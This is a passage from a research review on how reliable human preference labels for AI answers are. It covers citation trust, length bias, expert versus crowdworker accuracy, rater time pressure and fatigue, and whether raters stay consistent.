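Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, although they trusted random links less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and just moving the mouse over the number to see the web address counted as a check. The answers with random links that people did check had an average trust rating of 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations. The difference was not significant,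 but random links clearly no longer had an advantage. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it, so this comparison can't show that checking lowered their trust.

Participants in that experiment saw one answer at a time. For pairwise comparisons, the largest body of evidence comes from Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*. Their platform, part of Chatbot Arena, let visitors compare answers from two models that could search the web, and collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks. For about 800 conversations, a language model read the cited pages and labelled each one as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The researchers then added these counts to the Bradley-Terry formula:

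log-odds that A wins = (rA − rB) + β × (A's count − B's count)

A positive β means that voters tend to prefer the answer with more citations of that kind. The counts are standardized, so a coefficient gives the effect of a fairly typical difference between two answers. With β = 0.29, an answer that is one unit ahead on this scale and otherwise equal wins about 57% of votes.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to questions about scientific literature. Its 102 initial voters were researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training.

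| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (combined with contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | No clear effect | Included above |
| Total number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |

Search Arena's visitors rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, while the researchers on SciArena preferred answers whose sources backed their claims. One likely reason is that the researchers know the subject better. They may see from a paper's title that it has nothing to do with the claim, whereas an ordinary visitor would have to read the page.

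Other differences could explain part of the contrast. Search Arena counted some mild faults as "irrelevant", such as a claim that went slightly beyond what the page said, and voters may reasonably have found those citations useful. SciArena put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, so the contradicting ones may be responsible for much of the penalty. Both SciArena models also worked from the same retrieved papers, which may have made a misused source easier to notice. Both studies used a language model, which can make mistakes, to decide whether a source supported a claim.

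The choice of statistical controls matters too. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, controlling for how varied the sources were and how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. Zhao and colleagues had found a slight preference for more citations, but in this analysis an answer with more citations was less likely to win, by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation. Greater variety of sources raised its chances by 1.8 points. If the sign of an effect can change this way, the similarity between 0.29 and 0.27 in Search Arena also deserves some caution.

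Hou and colleagues also examined ResearchQA, a smaller dataset with 169 usable comparisons by annotators with PhD-level training. Answers with more "mismatched" citations were 10.1 points less likely to win. Citations are mismatched when those in the text disagree with the reference list, as when an answer cites source 7 but lists only six references. The term does not refer to whether a source supports the claim, so a rater can see a mismatch without opening any of the sources.

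These results are compatible if raters penalise the citation faults they can easily see. Anyone can see that a reference is missing, and a researcher may easily recognise an irrelevant paper, but an irrelevant web page looks like a good source unless the rater opens it. Ding and colleagues' finding that people rarely check citations fits this explanation. A direct test would be to show the same pairs of answers to researchers and ordinary users, with and without the relevant passage displayed beside each citation.

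### The pull of longer answers

Voters on every platform in the table below tend to prefer longer answers. The table's coefficients are based on Arena's style adjustment, a method that LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, first applied to length, headings, bold text and lists. Most of the coefficients come from a comparison by Zhao and colleagues, and the one for factual lookups comes from Miroyan and colleagues. The last column gives the win rate for an answer one unit longer than its competitor but otherwise equal.

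| Platform | Length coefficient | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search Arena, all questions | 0.33 | 58% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 0.27 | 57% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.25 | 56% |
| Search Arena, factual lookups only | 0.16 | 54% |
| SciArena | 0.14 | 54% |

Comparisons between platforms are only rough, because the unit of length depends on how much answers vary in length on each platform. SciArena also told its models to write plain text and removed any remaining formatting, so its voters saw less variation in style.

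None of these effects alone would produce the 70% pull in the opening calculation, but longer answers usually differ in other ways too. In Search Arena, an answer one unit ahead in both length and number of citations would win about 63% of votes if the two effects added up. With a 20% detection rate, a pull of about that size is enough to erase the correct answer's lead. The true figure is probably lower than 63%, because longer answers tend to contain more citations and the two coefficients may partly measure the same thing.

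Expertise doesn't reliably remove the preference for longer answers. Hou and colleagues found no significant length effect in their reanalysis of SciArena, but in ResearchQA an answer was 21.4 points more likely to win for each standard deviation of extra length. However, every ResearchQA comparison in their sample was between the same two models, so the effect may partly reflect other differences between them.

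A preference for longer answers can also be sensible, since they often contain more useful information. For model judges, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* separates the amount of information in an answer from qualities such as correctness that don't depend on length. Voters also seem to weigh length differently depending on the question. In Search Arena, length mattered less than half as much when they wanted to look up a fact. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers scored longer answers higher only until the answers became repetitive.

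Votes alone can't show how much of the effect of style on raters' choices is a mistake. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which adjusts rankings for emotional tone, acknowledges that its data are observational and that answers with a positive tone may also be better in other ways. To separate style from these other qualities, researchers would need pairs of answers that differ in style but state the same facts.

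### When accurate answers win

Comparisons can be a good way to judge overall quality. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers produced answers at several intended levels of quality, and people judged them either by comparing pairs or by scoring each answer against an expert-written rubric. The comparisons recovered the intended order much better, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.15 for the rubric scores. But a generally worse answer gives a rater many more clues than a good answer with one wrong date.

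Some evidence also suggests that people choose better-informed answers without citations to guide them. Miroyan and colleagues entered two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the general Chatbot Arena, one with web search and one without, and hid the search version's citations. Across 544 comparisons, voters had no clear overall preference, but they favoured the search version on factual lookups (p = 0.012). The researchers attribute this to its more precise figures, dates and names. Those details may well have been more accurate, but we can't tell from the votes whether people recognised that or simply liked the precision.

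Showing raters the evidence may help more. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters saw two conversations about the same question and the source material needed to judge the final answers. When they preferred one answer, they agreed with a model judge's correctness scores in 41 of 57 cases, or 72%. Only eight people took part, and the model judge may have been wrong in some cases. The raters called another 39 pairs equally good, so even with the source material they stated a preference in fewer than 60% of comparisons.

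## Do experts judge more accurately than crowdworkers?

Experts do better on questions that a crowdworker can't settle by looking something up, but they also miss errors and often disagree with each other. The comparison is difficult partly because researchers use "expertise" to mean a cardiologist's knowledge of the heart, a fact-checker's skill at tracing claims to their sources, or an experienced rater's familiarity with the rating guidelines. A rater may have one of these without the others. In the medical study, for example, medical professionals who could rely on memory found fewer errors than students and AI researchers who had to find sources.

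### How far web access gets a non-expert

GPQA, a 2023 test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, gives a fairly clean measure of how much subject knowledge helps. Its non-experts were highly skilled, could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that they answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 65% for experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field.

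Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the share they know, k, follows from

k + (1 − k) × 0.25 = score

That share is about 12% for the non-experts and 53% for the experts.

Most raters face easier questions than GPQA's, such as when the Suez Canal opened, because GPQA's writers chose questions that a web search would not answer. GPQA's participants also answered the questions themselves instead of judging an answer that a model had written and explained.

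The GPQA experts still got 35% of the questions wrong, or 26% after discounting questions that they later recognised as flawed. A single expert's verdict is therefore a poor reference label for questions this hard. Diamond, GPQA's best-known subset, can't be used to measure the size of the expert advantage, because it includes only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

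### When both groups see the same answers

In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two experts compared each pair of answers, and the groups were meant to differ in subject knowledge. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. In 9.2% of these pairs (about 265), the two groups picked different answers. In another 14.4%, one group picked a winner and the other called a tie.

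Experts disagreed with each other much more often. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of all 10,461 pairs. Jha also examined MT-Bench, a dataset in which the benchmark's own authors and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same answers. Those two groups picked opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparable cases, close to the 9.2% for experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref. The datasets cover different tasks and models, but the similarity is a reason not to attribute all of the MultiPref figure to subject knowledge.

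MultiPref has no reference labels either, so we can't tell whether the experts or the crowdworkers were right when they disagreed. The experts may have caught an error, or they may have liked a more technical answer.

Replacing expert labels with crowd labels did not change the ranking of the six models in MultiPref, because most of the differences on individual pairs of answers cancelled out. Jha estimates, however, that the same switch would change at least one model's position in 86% of rankings of ten evenly spaced models. Differences on individual pairs matter more when developers use the labels to test a model judge, because the judge's score can depend on who did the labelling. All three judges that Jha tested agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

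*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate three models' answers to 30 health questions from Reddit. Participants saw the three models' answers together but rated each one separately. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between models, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. This may be because the two groups rated different qualities. The physicians scored qualities such as medical accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople scored trustworthiness, usefulness for deciding what to do and ease of understanding. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete.

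The physicians flagged a hallucination in only one of their 450 ratings. Either the answers contained almost no hallucinations, or the physicians missed some, as happened in the larger medical study.

Experts' advantage can also disappear as models improve. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers compare human and AI excerpts. When the models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. The general readers chose the AI excerpt for quality in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model.

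*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found a similar gap of 38.7 percentage points between expert and lay judges of writing quality. The gap shrank to 6.7 points after the models were further trained on particular authors' books, possibly because this removed the clichés and awkward phrasing that experts had been noticing. These are judgements of taste, but experts could lose their advantage on factual errors in the same way, since a doctor who spots bad answers by their clumsy terminology will find them harder to spot once models write like doctors.

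### Crowdworkers and experts on emotional support

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared crowdworkers with three communication experts on 200 conversations. In each conversation, one person described a personal problem and another person, not a model, offered support. Both groups answered the same 21 questions, such as whether the supporter had validated the other person's feelings. The three experts were among the study's authors, and their median rating served as the reference label.

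The clearest contrast comes from 50 conversations about problems at work. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the other person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. One supporter wrote "we all wish things were different", which the experts called dismissive because it treated a personal difficulty as something everyone goes through. One of four crowdworkers agreed with the experts, while the other three saw validation, understanding and encouragement to say more.

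The 48% is the share of conversations in which at least one crowdworker made this mistake, so the error rate for individual crowdworkers could be much lower. A typical conversation had three crowdworkers, and if each independently had a 20% chance of making the mistake, at least one would make it in 49% of conversations (1 − 0.80³).

Across all 21 questions, the median chance-corrected agreement was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 questions, so if the experts are right, the crowd's ratings were systematically too high.

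Whether experts judge more accurately depends on what the rating is for. For nine of the questions, the people who had received the support also said how it made them feel. On six of those, their answers matched the crowdworkers' ratings better than the experts' (0.33 against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers may both just be generous raters. But a recipient's own answer seems a better reference label than an expert's for whether that person felt supported. The experts' labels are more useful for judging whether a reply followed good practice, though one of the three experts had trained with another, so some of their agreement may reflect shared teaching.

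For 50 of the conversations, the crowdworkers had received up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice judgements. Kumar and colleagues conclude that this did not close the gap with experts. The gap clearly remained in ratings of whether the supporter explored the other person's feelings, where the trained crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was 0.51, while pairs of experts reached 0.74 to 0.84. On expressions of warmth, though, the trained crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was 0.70, higher than the agreement between any pair of experts. The trained and untrained crowdworkers judged different conversations, so the study can't show how much the training helped.

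In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison, in which two clinically trained raters and 94 laypeople looked for nine behaviours in GPT-5.6's replies to distressed Reddit users. Three of the behaviours were forms of endorsement, such as agreeing with the user about who was to blame. Endorsement can confirm a one-sided account, though it isn't a factual error and can be appropriate.

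Both experts found the same endorsement in 30 cases, and a majority of the lay raters caught 18 of them (60%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. The lay raters used a plain-language version of the experts' list, so they missed the other 12 even though they were looking for them.

They also rated friend-style and therapist-style replies as about equally helpful, although the friend-style replies contained more endorsement, so a preference label based on helpfulness would probably not penalise endorsement. The experts also had difficulty identifying endorsement, with chance-corrected agreement of only 0.40.

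### What a claim of expertise is worth

Online platforms let researchers select crowdworkers by the skills listed in their profiles. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) tested whether this works for a language task. Participants read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" referred to a group, to a specific person, or to no one in particular, as in "any expert worth their salt". All participants received the same training, in which they read a 250-word explanation and worked through ten examples, and then judged 48 comments. Hartmann wrote the reference labels, which agreed well with a colleague's (0.83 after correcting for chance).

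| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who declared expertise in English language | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other crowdworkers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Locally recruited students | 7 | 80.8% |

Declaring expertise made no difference to crowdworkers' scores. One likely reason is that the platform, Prolific, offered only the broad category "English language", which people could select without having studied linguistics. The students, whom Hartmann had recruited for their good results in linguistics classes, scored 12 points higher despite being non-native speakers.

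With only seven students, that lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.104), and it may not come from linguistics alone. Two of the students had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, and some crowdworkers may have paid less attention.

Subject knowledge can also lower a rater's score, because a rater who knows the subject may override a flawed guideline. For example, the instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many participants treated them as referring to no one in particular. Hartmann thinks some were drawing on what they had learned elsewhere, and revised the categories as a result.

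### Experts disagree most on the hard cases

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) recruited five political scientists to classify texts in their own fields. Two judged whether UN speeches presented climate change as a security issue, and three judged whether World Bank loan conditions concerned fiscal policy. Each group had 20 texts, the ten on which ten language models had agreed most and the ten on which they had agreed least.

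| Who was compared | Agreement on texts where models agreed | Agreement on texts that divided models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 93% | 60% |
| The three researchers with each other | 93% | 60% |
| Crowdworkers with each other | 60% | 66% |
| Experts with crowdworkers | 68% | 66% |

The questions had yes-or-no answers, so two people guessing at random would agree half the time. On the easy texts, the experts were far more consistent than the crowdworkers, but so were the researchers, who were political science PhD students without special knowledge of every topic. Careful reading may therefore have mattered more than specialist knowledge. On the hard texts, the experts agreed with crowdworkers slightly more often than with each other, but five experts and 20 texts per topic are too few to support a firm conclusion from that difference.

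When two experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, either one of them is wrong or the question is unclear. Nakamura and colleagues found evidence of unclear questions. Another task asked whether Cold War policy advice discussed an adversary's domestic politics. After they wrote more precise instructions for it, their own chance-corrected agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and crowdworkers also agreed with one another more. Crowdworkers' education and political knowledge did not reliably predict how closely they matched the researchers once the analysis accounted for the task.

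Physicians show the same variation when they grade medical answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that in HealthBench, a large benchmark of health conversations, physicians agree on whether an answer meets a criterion 55% to 75% of the time. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports agreement from 67% on one set of diagnostic cases to 92% on another. When two groups of physicians graded the same answers for *ClinConsensus* (2026), their disagreements often involved plausible answers that left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. Experts may notice such omissions more easily than crowdworkers, but they still have to decide whether an omission counts as an error.

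Lawyers can agree closely when they have detailed criteria. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers who used a breakdown of the legal issues in each case reached chance-corrected agreement of 0.87. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts scored 50 exam answers from 0 to 10 after only brief instructions, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.70. The two figures measure different things, and neither comparison included laypeople, so they don't show that crowdworkers would do worse.

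### One expert or several crowdworkers?

The argument for hiring experts is that raters can't catch an error they don't understand. GPQA supports this for difficult science, and so does SciArena, where researchers favoured answers with citations that backed their claims. But experts cost more, and *AI Consilium* (2026) describes physician review of free-form medical answers as expensive and variable. Experts' knowledge is also narrow. GPQA's non-experts were highly skilled but scored only nine points above chance outside their own fields. A developer with prompts on hundreds of subjects would need many kinds of expert and a way to send each prompt to the right one.

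The same money could pay for several crowdworkers, whose answers could be combined by majority vote. In the pronoun study, the majority verdict of the students and the crowdworkers who declared expertise was right 86.2% of the time, although individually they averaged about 70%. In the empathy study, averaging the crowdworkers' ratings did not bring them up to the experts' level. The difference makes sense if raters' mistakes were scattered in the pronoun study but mostly went in the same direction in the empathy study, because combining judgments cancels only scattered mistakes.

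For factual errors, a majority vote can even make detection worse. Suppose three raters work independently and each notices a particular error 20% of the time. At least two of them notice it in

3 × 0.20² × 0.80 + 0.20³ = 0.104

or about 10% of cases. If a single flag were enough to send an answer for checking, the same three people would catch 49%, with more false alarms. Three experts who each missed most errors would have the same problem, so a developer who pays for experts also needs a rule that doesn't let two of them outvote the one who looked something up.

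## What do time limits, fatigue and working conditions do to judgement?

Contractors who rate answers for Google report having two to five minutes for tasks that would take much longer to check properly. Such limits probably make raters miss more errors, but researchers have measured the effect only indirectly, mostly on tasks other than comparing answers.

### How long a careful check takes

Suppose a rater compares two answers of about 450 words each, which together make 20 different factual claims, one of them false. If each claim takes one to two minutes to search, checking them all takes roughly 20 to 40 minutes.

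Those figures are assumptions, but there is some evidence on reading time. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories of about this length, taking a median of 5.2 minutes per pair with no facts to look up. They answered six questions about each pair, so a rater with only one question might be quicker. With five minutes allowed for reading and choosing, a full check would take 25 to 45 minutes.

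| Time allowed for the pair | Time left for searching | Claims checked | Chance of checking the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | None | 0 | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 2–5 | 10–25% |
| 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 5–10 | 25–50% |
| 25 minutes | 20 minutes | 10–20 | 50–100% |

The figures in the last column are for a rater who picks claims at random. A rater who knows the subject can do better by skipping familiar claims, while one who checks only what looks suspicious will do worse if the false claim looks ordinary, like the wrong date in the Suez answer.

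### What raters say about their deadlines

The best-documented time limits are those set for the contractors who rated Bard, Google's chatbot in 2023. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, Bloomberg, 2023) described internal documents that gave contractors as little as three minutes to audit an answer. Some contractors earned as little as $14 an hour, and they assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without expertise in them.

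The instructions also asked raters to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", and did not require them to check facts rigorously when they judged helpfulness. In one example, the guidelines treated it as a minor error that an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. Some of the errors that reach a model's training data may therefore come from raters who followed the instructions.

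Ed Stackhouse, who had worked as a Google rater for ten years, gave a similar account in a union press release, *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023). He said that raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten minutes to verify, and that an automated system could lock slow raters out of paid work for days or weeks. Raters could hand back tasks with too little time, he said, but doing this too often could also get them locked out. Alba interviewed Stackhouse too, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

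Google disputed the claim that an AI system automatically flagged workers for exceeding time targets. It told Bloomberg that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy, that ratings do not directly affect the model's output, and that it has other ways to improve accuracy. It also said that its suppliers, as the employers, set pay, hours and tasks.

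A later survey suggests that the problem extends beyond Bard. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of the 69% whose jobs set an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. One contractor on Google projects described checking facts all day with five minutes per task. Of all respondents, 46% said that at least several times a week they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

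The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The sample also included people who moderate content or rate search results. The percentages therefore don't measure how common these conditions are among people who compare model answers.

Pay rules can discourage checking even without a strict deadline. One worker told the survey's organisers that someone who spent ten minutes on a five-minute task would be paid for only five. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, that worker would earn $1.25 for the task, an effective $7.50 an hour. At the same median wage, the full check estimated above would cost $6.25 to $11.25 per rater for each comparison, which helps explain why companies set limits.

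### Rating answers outside one's knowledge

In December 2024, Google reportedly told raters for the contractor GlobalLogic to stop skipping prompts that required expertise they lacked. They were instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying that they didn't know the area. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays this from a TechCrunch report on internal guidance.

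Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy because raters would judge only what they understood. This defence is reasonable if Google rates formatting and accuracy separately. But an overall preference combines the two, so raters who can't see an error may still choose the wrong answer for its style. Their notes would help only if somebody used them to give those choices less weight or send the answers to an expert.

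Later reports concern pay and job security more than accuracy. Eidelson (2025) reported in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* that a union had filed a complaint accusing GlobalLogic of banning discussion of wages in its internal forums and firing a rater for raising the subject. At the time, GlobalLogic managed about 1,800 people who worked on Google's AI products. Google said that Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, was responsible for their employment conditions. When HR Grapevine (2025) reported on the dispute that September, Google named GlobalLogic and its subcontractors as the employers.

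Four people who trained AI for Uber's new contracting business told Business Insider that it paid more per hour than their previous jobs of this kind, though they also complained of chaotic scheduling (Bitter, 2026, *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*). None of these reports compares the accuracy of raters who work under different conditions.

### Does more time make raters more accurate?

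*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists time pressure among the reasons that raters make snap judgements. This is plausible, but no published experiment seems to have randomly assigned raters different time limits and compared their preference labels. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks.

In a pilot for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), crowdworkers had 90 seconds for half of the questions and 120 seconds for the other half. The longer limit helped most when they had only the passage, and seemed to matter less when they also had written arguments for the possible answers. Extra time may therefore be most useful when people have to find the evidence themselves, as raters do when they check a claim. However, both limits were short, and the 30 seconds between them is less than the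 time a single search takes in the estimate above.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared decisions people made with an AI assistant, with and without a timer on screen. The researchers measured over-reliance, which means following the assistant's advice when it is wrong and the person would have done better alone. When people saw the advice before making their own decision, they were faster, and they over-relied more whether or not there was a timer. Without a timer, it made little difference to accuracy whether the advice came before or after their own decision, but with one, people were less accurate in a version that mixed the two orders than in the others. The task did not involve checking facts, so the results may not carry over to raters who use automated checks.

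People who spend longer on fact-checking tend to do it better. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of crowdworkers who judged the truth of public statements, found that returning workers spent more time and gave better judgements than newcomers. But careful people may be more likely to return, and practice may improve accuracy, so the extra time may not be why they did better.

### Fatigue over a long job

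*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of fatigue. Three students, all native speakers of the southern African language Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. After a short training round, they worked through seven batches of 500 tweets, and the software recorded the time of every label.

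| Measure | Early in the job | Late in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Chance-corrected agreement | 0.92 (batch 1) | 0.60 (batch 7) |
| Average run of identical labels | 1.4–1.5 (training round) | 1.7–1.9 (batches 6 and 7) |
| Median time between labels | About 20 seconds (training round) | Under 9 seconds (batch 6) |

Longer runs can mean that someone has stopped thinking about each item and is repeating the last label. The increase was clear for two of the students and weaker for the third. But a change in the tweets could also lengthen the runs. In the finished dataset, about 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If labels with those shares came in random order, the average run would be

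1 / (1 − (0.15² + 0.42² + 0.43²)) = 1.6

An even mix of the three labels would give 1.5. The observed values are all fairly close to that, so some of the growth could come from a less even mix of tweets in the later batches.

Faster work did not predict lower agreement. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most sharply between batches 4 and 5, after their speed had levelled off. The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart.

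That result is hard to interpret because the gaps grew as the job went on, from less than a day on average in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last. Tiredness, forgotten rules and end-of-term deadlines could all have contributed. The software hid each student's labels from the others, but students who labelled the same tweet at almost the same time may have been working together and discussing it.

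The study had only three people, no random assignment and no independent check of the labels, so it can't show that fatigue caused errors. It also measured judgements of sentiment, not facts. But it does show that a good overall figure can hide a decline, since agreement across the whole job was still 0.76.

The students who compared stories, by contrast, kept a steady pace through their 60 pairs, which they finished within a week. But Abdulmumin and colleagues' results suggest that a steady pace does not guarantee steady judgement. Three of the seven students reported fatigue. One thought it would have changed their choices, and the other two said "maybe". Agreement among the students could not reveal a decline, because it was close to chance overall, at 0.07.

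### Why more labels may not help

Collecting more labels cancels out only random mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that strain may push many raters' choices in the same direction. The reward model would then learn from an average of rested and strained judgements, and a larger sample would estimate that average more precisely without removing the bias.

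An invented example shows the effect. Rested raters notice an error 20% of the time and tired raters 5% of the time. Everyone who notices it picks the correct answer, while 60% of those who miss it prefer the wrong answer's style:

Rested: 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.52

Tired: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.43

If each group supplies half of the labels, the correct answer wins 47.5% of comparisons, whereas it would win a narrow majority with rested raters alone. Buying more labels in the same proportions would not correct this.

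Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis to test. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and less from people who rank answers. But the two kinds of work can overlap. Google's contractors told Alba they had encountered war footage and child sexual abuse material in their routine work. Public preference datasets usually leave out raters' workload, breaks and previous tasks, so outside researchers can't easily check whether these affected the labels.

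### Handing the task to a chatbot

Raters who face tight deadlines and aren't paid for extra time also have a reason to paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. Nvidia's guidelines forbid this, but it is unclear how often paid raters do it.

A verdict copied from a chatbot could be more accurate than the rater's own, since GPT-5 found about three times as many errors as a typical first-pass rater in the medical study. But the label would no longer record a person's preference. Raters who consulted the same chatbot would share its mistakes, and their agreement would make the labels look more reliable than they were. A developer who used those labels to test a model judge would unknowingly be comparing one model with another.

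## Would the same rater choose the same answer again?

Raters usually choose the same answer again, but far from always. In one of the few direct tests, ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, repeated the comparisons three days later, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

Two raters can disagree because their tastes differ, even if each would make the same choice again. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two answers were and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. Each person's judgements were highly stable, but agreement between people about similarity of meaning was only 0.33 after correcting for chance. A rater may also choose consistently without being able to explain the choice, or even remember it a minute later.

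### Repeating the same comparison

The 68% comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, whose participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on facts about the participant. When people had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that gap could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17), but the researchers kept only the strong preferences for their experiments. Some of the people who didn't repeat their choice may have chosen "about the same" rather than the other answer.

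To see what 68% means for a single label, suppose that a rater has a usual preference in every pair and follows it 80% of the time. Two choices match if both follow the usual preference or both go against it:

0.80² + 0.20² = 0.68

On this simple model, about one recorded choice in five goes against the rater's own usual preference.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar inconsistency on hard choices. It asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and each person completed three to five sessions. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details to keep people from recognising the pairs. On average, people departed from their own most common choice about 6% of the time on the most stable pair and 20% on the least stable. Pairs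 with more conflicting considerations were less stable. The 20% figure is equivalent to the 68% consistency above.

Neither study planted factual errors. A rater who looks up the date of the Suez Canal on Monday but only skims the same answers on Thursday may choose differently because they checked less carefully, even if their preferences haven't changed.

People can also contradict themselves within a single session. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four models side by side, then ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100. The model with the highest rating also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% if people had answered at random. Their general wishes seemed steadier. When participants saw a description of good AI behaviour that they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. However, people may readily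 endorse a statement presented to them as their own.

### How often raters agree

Inconsistency limits how much raters can agree. Two raters with identical preferences who each choose accordingly 80% of the time will agree on only 68% of pairs. Low agreement can therefore occur even when raters want the same things, though it can also reflect real differences between them, including ones linked to their backgrounds.

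Agreement in preference datasets is often around this level or lower. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that researchers and raters agreed about 63% of the time in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 169,000 comparisons. When Wu had 50 new crowdworkers judge pairs from the same dataset, their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

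Rates from other datasets need some conversion because raters had more options. For *SocialArena* (2026), three raters gave each item one of four labels. All three agreed on 39% of items, two of the three agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. When two of three raters agree, one of the three possible pairs of raters matches, so the agreement between any two raters was

0.392 + 0.525 / 3 = 0.567

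or 57%, compared with 25% if they had picked labels at random.

A majority vote can still be reliable when individual raters disagree. In *PanicToCalm* (2025), three experts chose the more appropriate reply in each of 50 pairs. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.42, but their majority vote matched GPT-4o's choice in 88% of cases.

### Similar prompts are not repeated comparisons

Ghafouri and colleagues report much higher inconsistency. They searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where the same person had rated similar prompts, and counted two scores as conflicting if they were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The median rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% of those in PluriHarms.

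In PRISM, people typed a prompt, saw up to four answers from different models and scored each one. The researchers matched pairs by prompt, but the answers could differ. If one answer was good and another poor, a careful rater should have given them different scores. The PRISM figure therefore does not mean that people changed their minds about half of the answers.

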